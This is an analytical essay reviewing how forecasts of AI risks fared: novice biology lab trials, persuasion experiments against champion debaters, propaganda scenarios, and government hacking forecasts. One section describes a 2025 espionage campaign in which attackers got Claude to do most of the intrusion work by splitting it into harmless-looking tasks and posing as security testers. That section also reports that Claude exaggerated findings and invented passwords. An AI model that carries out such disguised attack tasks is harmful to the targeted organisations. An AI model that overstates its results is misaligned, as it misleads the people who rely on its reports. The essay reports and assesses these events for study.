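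Beginners may also have used the models badly. The Virology Capabilities Test gives a model a clear question written by a specialist, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, argued in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that such trials could therefore underestimate what models can do in the real world. He noted that people there have longer to learn and can build better tools. However, people who used the models more did not do noticeably better in the cell-growing task.

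The models also made mistakes, and these mattered more than Hong and colleagues had realised. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces and method and needs no laboratory skill at that stage. Of the participants with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The researchers found that 31 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, and that the models had often given bad advice.

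Of the 29 who used a workable combination, 12 (41%) succeeded. These 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to that rate. But the finding weakens the view that practical skill is a barrier AI can't lower. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled poorly worded questions better. If they are right, part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results was a temporary weakness of the 2025 models.

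### How the forecasters changed their minds

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. A quarter of forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or below, and another quarter put it at 1% or above.

This median is surprising because experts in the earlier survey said the risk would be 1.5% once a model could match a top team of virologists. By the time the second group answered, o3 had done so, yet their median was the same as the first group's median without that condition. The groups and definitions were not identical, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that a test score can seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it and no disaster has followed.

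Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it and 9 raising it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small given that the result surprised most of the forecasters, but a trial with beginners provides little evidence about the experts and organised groups who might also cause an outbreak.

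The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without them.

Forecasters could have made both errors if they assumed that doing well on a virology test and being useful in a laboratory go closely together. On that assumption, they would expect a top score to take a long time, because useful laboratory help seemed far off, and they would expect the help to arrive once the score did. The score came more than five years early, but the help that forecasters expected from the models of 2025 had not appeared by the end of that summer.

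Some of the delay may come from the time it takes to run a trial. Researchers can give a new model a written test soon after its release, but the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four leading models while it was running. According to METR, companies could take scores below those of experts as a sign that the danger was low, but a high score does not show that the danger is high.

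The forecasters had originally predicted that 27% of beginners with models would complete the core tasks in 2025. After seeing the result, they predicted 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Like the forecasts of the virology score, the new forecasts assume slow progress. The improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the 2026 models suggests that these forecasts could be too low.

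## Predictions of mass propaganda and superhuman persuasion

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were most concerned about false information and manipulation, but few people made checkable predictions about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, and Sam Altman, who runs it, came close. In 2021 Kokotajlo described how AI propaganda would divide the internet by 2026. In 2023 Altman predicted that AI would be superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman in general.

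Altman's prediction of an AI ability has fared better than Kokotajlo's prediction of a change in society. By 2026, AI models were better than champion debaters at changing strangers' minds in typed conversations, but the separate internets that Kokotajlo imagined had not appeared.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He made the story as realistic as he could but gave no probabilities, and he expected events to diverge from it quickly.

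Propaganda is the first serious social harm in the story. By 2024, "massive models are being fine-tuned to persuade/propagandize", meaning that people give them extra training for that purpose. Russia and other states use language models to produce far more online propaganda at low cost. Political campaigns use polls to find which content pushes people towards a chosen opinion, and train models to produce more of it. Social networks use AI to censor posts and to nudge users away from writing offensive ones. Companies train chatbots partly on whether they convince people to hold "better views".

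In one predicted scenario, AI propaganda has become more powerful "surprisingly fast" by 2026, and the laws against it are patchy and often poorly enforced. The internet is "divided into territories" for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay mainly in one territory and adopt the opinions promoted there. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system, but its propaganda is years out of date because it runs on older models. Many Western governments can barely function because their politicians have absorbed the same propaganda as everyone else.

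This was gloomier than the view Kokotajlo had published a year earlier. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he wrote that progress in persuasion would probably be "gradual and slow" and that defences would improve too. He expected society to become somewhat, but not dramatically, worse at working out what was true.

### How the scenario fared

In 2025, a reader graded 35 claims from Kokotajlo's passages on 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The completely right share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grading took about an hour and was mostly intuitive, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo had generally predicted technology better than its effects on society.

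The 35 claims range from chip shortages to chatbots, so a good overall score doesn't show that he was right about propaganda. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* calls the scenario almost entirely correct but lists the rise in AI propaganda as one of its few misses.

Kokotajlo agrees. When Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said he had "basically missed this". AI propaganda had appeared, but less of it than he had feared. The closest thing to separate internets was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, and the growth of rivals such as Bluesky. Kokotajlo didn't count this as a correct prediction, because many left-wing users had stayed on X. AI also had little to do with the split.

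He was unsure why he had been wrong. He usually answered that governments, companies and political campaigns had been slower to use the technology than he feared, but he had begun to doubt this. He also thought he had assumed that a political trend would continue, and it then reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to him left-wing and willing to influence debate through moderation. That later became unfashionable, and some of the companies came to support Donald Trump. Collier suggested a technical reason: developers have found it hard to give a model political views that differ from those in its training text.

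Kokotajlo may also have overestimated the power of propaganda. He has since said that Russian disinformation seems to have mattered somewhat less in 2016 than he thought when he wrote the scenario. If earlier propaganda changed few minds, producing more of it at lower cost would not necessarily change many more.

Kokotajlo is unsure whether he was wrong. He told Collier that he had "huge error bars" and that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising, or it might be negligible. People who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and a company that wanted to shift its users' opinions would do so too subtly for outsiders to notice. He doubted that any company was doing this, partly because no employee had come forward. Studies of the 2024 elections generally found that AI-generated content had little measurable effect, but they could not have detected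 every kind of hidden influence.

Despite this uncertainty, at least part of the scenario did not happen. Subtle influence is hard to measure, but people would have noticed if each political camp had its own email and payment systems.

### What would count as superhuman persuasion

On 25 October 2023, Altman posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which received 3.7 million views. Fox News treated the post as a warning in Lee's *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023).

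The post gave no date, and Altman did not say which humans AI would have to beat. The easiest standard is the average person, who has no training in persuasion. Beating the best human persuaders is harder, and closer to what people mean when they call a chess program superhuman. A whole campaign would be harder still to beat, because its staff can choose whom to approach, contact them repeatedly over months, and enlist their friends and neighbours.

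Forecasters had put odds on a model being rated High for persuasion under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, so that rating can't settle whether the predictions came true. Most of the useful evidence comes from experiments in which people talk to either a model or another person without knowing which.

### Models against ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. An early version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported 150 debates in each condition and 820 participants in all.

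When GPT-4 had personal information about people, the odds that they would move towards its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily have been chance.

The experiment shows that a model with personal information could beat ordinary people who lacked it, but not that the information was the reason. At first, the result seemed to confirm a common fear, that AI would be persuasive because it could tailor its arguments to each person. Salvi and colleagues had reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with personal information and GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, they published an *Author Correction* that fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.07).

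The human debaters may also not have been trying very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by paying human persuaders for success. Some of the 1,242 participants in their main experiment took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

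Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a person argued for wrong answers and to 55% when Claude did.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly a point with each question. Quiz takers followed Claude much less often once they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, but they did not react this way to human persuaders. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than people at misleading quiz takers but had no significant lead overall.

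By 2025, some models had met the easiest standard for Altman's prediction. But the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, who wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

### Where the persuasive power comes from

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led the largest experiments on persuasion by AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured a model's effect as the difference in final ratings between the people it tried to persuade and a control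 group.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, so the fear that seemed to follow from the debate experiment looks exaggerated.

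Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well. Strategies that produced more factual claims, true or not, tended to be more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method close to the one Kokotajlo had imagined campaigns using. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

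So by the spring of 2025, a group without much computing power could have built a fairly persuasive propaganda model. A lack of technology might help explain why Kokotajlo's scenario didn't come true in 2024, but it doesn't explain the failure in the scenario's last year well.

The methods that made the models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o focused on providing information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

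The false claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The false claims more likely arise because a model makes more mistakes when it produces many claims quickly. This is only mildly reassuring, since people still hear them.

### Models against champion debaters

The strongest test of Altman's prediction is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three of its four experiments used ten British policy questions and the same 0-to-100 scale. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with facts.

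Their opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. Another group had come through a tournament that began with 1,154 ordinary people. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

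| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models moved people by about 13 points on average, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none was more persuasive than AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

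The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their average effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models no longer did better than the coached debaters. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second.

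One could object that this makes the models superhuman typists and not superhuman persuaders. I don't think the objection

 succeeds, because nobody who uses a model to persuade people has a reason to slow it down. But it does matter for the comparison with a whole campaign. The debaters had to write every message during the conversation and could not paste in anything they had prepared, whereas a campaign can have a library of answers ready. The experiments also involved only strangers and only text. A friend, a doctor or a skilled speaker in the same room might do better than any of the debaters did.

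By mid-2026, models had matched the best human persuaders, at least in typed conversations between strangers, but nobody had tested a model against a whole campaign.

Altman also predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. The persuasion experiments began on 16 October 2025. The next day, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that OpenAI's newest model showed only a "glimmer" of doing new science, and that an AI would "someday" run his company much better than he did. By his own account, then, AI was not yet superhuman in general when the experiments started. Whether persuasion came "well before" depends on when general superhuman ability arrives and how it is defined.

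### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to models, debaters and canvassers, most of them about ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

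The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Still, the follow-up suggests that most of the effect of a single conversation wears off within a year. The models kept a lead of 1.5 points, which could matter in a very close vote but is far from the lasting control over opinion that "superhuman persuasion" might suggest.

### From opinions to actions

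People who change their answer on a survey may not change their behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to a model that tried to get them to support a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. They counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

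Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, although it still raised the share who signed by 16 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 24 points. The models mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, and got signatures mainly from people who already did.

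This limits what the contest with the debaters can show, because a model that is better at changing opinions might not be better at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested an action directly in the fourth experiment of that series. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or a model that discussed something else. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

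So the models' advantage extends to at least one kind of action. But giving away part of an unexpected £1 and signing a petition are both easy, and neither shows that a model could change how someone votes. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave.

### The problem of reach

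All of these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a propagandist would have to find people willing to spend several minutes discussing politics with a stranger or a machine. Models can supply their side of the conversations cheaply, but a million conversations of 14 minutes each, the typical length in the policy experiments, would take up about 233,000 hours of voters' time.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. A campaign might therefore gain more from reaching ten times as many people than from using a slightly better persuader. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but conversations are harder than short messages to deliver to people who have not asked for them.

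This probably best explains why Altman's prediction did well while Kokotajlo's did badly. Persuasive ability improved quickly, but mass propaganda also needs an audience, and the models did little to provide one.

That may be changing, as political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Some obvious defences may also be weak. Research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, and participants in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

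### Persuasion that nobody intends

A chatbot that people use every day already has an audience. Altman told Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose. He also said that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a small, unplanned influence could shift many opinions in the same direction.

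Some evidence suggests that chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to. Poungpeth (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined five models in everyday conversations where people wanted information or advice, and compared their replies with those of Reddit users. In conversations about mental health, the models more often appealed to emotion or encouraged people to see their situation differently. The Reddit users relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. Poungpeth suggests that this difference may help explain why people see models as objective. But the study counted persuasive techniques, which don't always change people's minds.

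Chatbots that flatter their users have also raised concern, and there have been reports of "AI psychosis", in which people appear to lose touch with reality during long conversations. Kokotajlo thinks harms of this kind are a better place to look for AI's persuasive power than political arguments. He told Collier that the influence would lie in a pattern of behaviour over many conversations, and that an outsider could not identify it in any single sentence.

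If that is right, Altman's prediction could matter more than the experiments so far suggest, since almost all of them measured one conversation at a time. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might learn to discount what a model tells them, as the quiz takers did after catching Claude in a mistake. Researchers could find out by following the opinions of regular chatbot users for a year or more and comparing models that lean in different directions.

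## 2023 forecasts that put hacking first

In the same week of October 2023 that Altman predicted superhuman persuasion, the British government published a forecast that digital risks, including cyberattacks and fraud, would be the most likely and most damaging dangers from generative AI up to 2025. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had put hacking first that June, for quite different reasons.

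The government thought AI was unlikely to automate hacking completely by 2025. That forecast was right, but by September 2025 AI was doing most of the work in an espionage campaign.

### The British government's ranking

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covered roughly the next 18 months and left out military uses. It was published a week before an international summit on AI safety. According to the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*, it was based partly on declassified intelligence. Officials expected AI to amplify existing dangers more than create new ones.

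The forecast divided the dangers into three overlapping groups. It rated digital risks highest for both likelihood and impact. It expected risks to political systems, such as the manipulation of whole populations, to grow as more people used the technology and become "as significant as digital risks". Physical risks would probably rise too, as companies and governments built AI into infrastructure.

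The list of the most significant risks included help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Officials thought AI could assemble the knowledge for an attack, but that attackers would still need components, equipment and hands-on skill. They wrote that reliance on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks, but that the barriers had been falling and AI could make them fall faster.

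For hacking, they expected faster and larger attacks, mainly through phishing messages tailored to each victim and through copied malware. Experiments in finding new software flaws and evading detection were much less mature. They judged AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

By "unlikely", the officials meant that full automation had a 25–35% chance, which is much higher than many readers would guess from the word. The term comes from a scale British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "almost certain" means 95–100%.

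The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks for the view that hacking would come first, because the digital group included scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as well as cyberattacks. Fraud alone might have kept that group in first place even if AI had turned out to be useless for breaking into computers.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecast

In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, published a more detailed forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

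| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, commercial hacking firms, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Tricking people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Moving through the network after breaking in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
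| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The pattern follows from what language models could already do in early 2024. They could write convincing phishing messages without the spelling mistakes that often expose them, and they could summarise stolen files quickly enough to help thieves find the valuable ones. The NCSC expected the more technical stages to still depend on human experts. It said more advanced uses would need good training data, money and skill, and were unlikely before 2025. Its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

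The NCSC's job is computer security, so it didn't compare hacking with biological weapons or propaganda. Its forecast is useful for checking how AI would help hackers, but it contains little about which hazard would come first.

### Steinhardt's model of 2030

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt extended past trends in computing power, data and test scores to describe a hypothetical language model of 2030. He thought people usually start from the current best system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which leads them to underestimate progress. His median forecast was that the model would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein engineering.

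He expected AI to have the most effect on work that suited a model's strengths, didn't require slow and costly physical experiments, and either could be split into reliable steps or provided automatic feedback.

Hacking did well on all of them. A model can usually tell immediately whether an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) has worked. It could practise on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and become very good at hacking before it attacked a real target. It could also search large programs for flaws for longer than a person would. Steinhardt estimated that whoever trained the model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work in 2.4 months, so it could attack many targets at once.

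He singled out one other misuse, manipulation. A model talking to a million people at once would gain more than a century of conversational experience every hour. He did not discuss biological weapons as a misuse, and his condition about physical experiments suggests a reason to expect slower progress in that area.

Steinhardt did think the model's autonomy would be limited. His "very rough" guess was that it could do the equivalent of several days of human work before it got stuck and someone had to reset or steer it.

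Both Steinhardt and the NCSC thought AI would help hackers. The NCSC expected it to make existing attackers somewhat faster in the near term, while Steinhardt expected it to eventually outperform them.

### How well AI could hack by the end of 2025

Government tests showed rapid improvement from a low base. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that in late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best models completed about half. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

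The length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and the institute estimated that it was doubling at least every eight months. At that pace it would reach 24 hours, or three working days, by mid-2028. By the end of 2025, then, Steinhardt's guess about autonomy already looked too cautious when applied to hacking.

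Models were still weak at long attacks. The institute tested them in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out attacks, and gave them nine targets to reach. It published results for the first three. Models reached the easiest of these increasingly often but rarely reached the other two.

OpenAI's results rose even faster. GPT-5 scored 27% on hacking-contest problems in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In these contests, known as capture-the-flag, a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

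OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) counts a problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts, so a score of 76% does not mean that the model would succeed in three of every four break-ins. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have a 72% chance of getting credit for the problem. A real attacker often can't risk eleven failures, because each one might alert the defenders.

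Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, saw no improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium problems and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI attributed much of the gain it saw to a feature that lets the model keep working after it has filled its short-term memory, and Irregular had little time to experiment with that feature. The model may have improved more at working for long periods than at hacking.

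In OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed six of the eight scenarios with published results, partly completed one and failed one. GPT-5 had failed all four scenarios for which it had results. But the range's networks had no defenders and less clutter than a real company's. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for hacking, partly because the model made too many mistakes. From December, though, OpenAI planned as though every new model might reach High.

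### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best evidence from outside the laboratory came from Anthropic. In mid-September 2025, it detected a group using Claude to try to break into the networks of technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins.

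The attackers split the work into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then searched the networks for weak points, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. It did this mostly with ordinary, freely available security tools.

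Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

Some academics doubted the estimate. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation a hybrid and said existing automation tools could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that AI had largely coordinated them. Outsiders can't verify the estimate because Anthropic holds the records.

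Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't measure how close the attack came to full automation. The few minutes of human attention included deciding whether to go ahead. People also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

AI was still clearly getting better at hacking and needing less human direction. People had directed an operation in June 2025 much more closely, and in Anthropic's tests, hacking ability had doubled in six months.

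### Whether "unlikely to fully automate" held

Officials never defined "fully automate computer hacking". By November 2025, OpenAI's model had carried out a simple attack from start to finish in a simulated network, which would meet a loose definition. But the officials were assessing risks to the public, so a fairer standard is a real attack on a defended target with nobody directing it.

By that standard they were right, since no such attack was publicly known by the end of 2025. The expert report chaired by Bengio concluded that AI was not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously and that it helped most in preparing them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Simulations support this conclusion. No model completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on an imitation company network before Claude Mythos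 Preview in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

The deadline strengthens this verdict, because the eighteen months from October 2023 ended in April 2025, five months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. But a single outcome can't show that 30% was the right probability. The same outcome would also have fit a forecast of 5%, and would have counted only slightly against one of 45%.

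In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* made a similar forecast with a later deadline. It said that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. This forecast was riskier because it covered a period when models began to complete long simulated attacks by themselves.

### How the other predictions fared

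The prediction that digital risks would be the most likely looks correct, since both criminals and states were using AI in cyberattacks by 2025. The NCSC (2024) had reported in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. But the NCSC was judging its own forecast, and it is hard to tell how much of any increase came from AI. Attacks might have risen anyway, or companies might have become better at detecting them. The claim that digital risks would also have the highest impact is even harder to check, because nobody has measured all three groups of risks on a common scale.

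Political risks probably did not become as significant as digital ones. Models became much more persuasive, but the Inside Privacy summary reports little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale. Such manipulation is hard to detect, so this conclusion is less certain than the one about automation. The officials seem to have made a milder version of Kokotajlo's mistake about propaganda.

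The forecast about physical attacks is consistent with the record, but possibly not for the reason officials emphasised. By 2025, models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Non-experts with a model also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. No known biological attack followed. Supply chains may be part of the explanation, but nearly all the beginners in the Active Site trial failed even though they had a laboratory and materials. Practical skill, which officials mentioned only briefly, may have been at least as large an obstacle.

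The NCSC correctly predicted in its table that AI would help a great deal with preparation. Its clearest mistake was expecting AI to give even the most capable states only minimal help with moving through a network after a break-in. Claude did much of this work in the espionage campaign, within the two years the forecast covered.

The NCSC had also expected advanced uses to depend on training AI with high-quality data, which would favour states with large collections of malware. The attackers in 2025 used a commercial model that Anthropic had built to be good at programming in general, and they apparently didn't need to train anything. They were still skilled and well funded, as the NCSC had expected the first advanced users to be.

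### Why analysts and developers ranked hazards differently

The British government and Amodei appear to disagree largely because their forecasts covered different periods, and they could both have been right. The government's 18 months ended in April 2025, and Amodei's window for biological misuse opened that July. Even if the government's "to 2025" meant the end of that year, the two forecasts overlapped by only about five months.

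The analysts also started from how likely an attack was. They defined a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent", so a danger counted for little unless someone intended harm. Amodei started from the damage an ability could do, whether or not anyone was known to be planning an attack. Over 18 months, an analyst would expect far more harm from the thousands of criminals already at work.

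Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, illustrates this reasoning. In the NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, the National Crime Agency judged that no other form of cybercrime was likely to replace it in 2024, because it paid well and had an established business model. Gangs often get into networks through phishing, which AI makes easier, so they had a reason to adopt AI as soon as it helped a little. Would-be makers of biological weapons are much rarer, and slightly better advice would still leave them with most of the work.

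Developers could see things the analysts couldn't, including their own unreleased models. The UK government acknowledged that it would probably lack full insight into companies' progress. But what developers learned also depended on which areas they studied, and by mid-2023 Anthropic had studied only biology in depth.

The analysts started by looking at existing criminals, which helped them predict who would misuse AI first but helped them less in predicting what AI would learn to do. In 2023 they considered finding software flaws an immature use of AI, and they expected most of the near-term harm to come from phishing and scams. By May 2025 the NCSC expected finding and exploiting flaws to be the most significant development in AI hacking. Steinhardt had identified that ability two years earlier by asking which skills a model could practise and check on its own.

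## Scored forecasts from 2022 and 2024

Two larger exercises collected numerical forecasts from many people on many questions. Their accuracy is easier to judge than that of the odds British officials gave fully automated hacking, which could be checked against only one outcome. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Two years later, people who followed AI closely predicted in a survey how OpenAI would rate its models for hacking, weapons, autonomy and persuasion by the end of 2025.

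The tournament's participants badly underestimated how well language models would do on tests. The survey respondents were much closer on most tests, but they underestimated how well models would do in hacking and biology.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams to debate them and write up the best arguments for high and low figures, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The organisers offered money for persuading others, but this had little effect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

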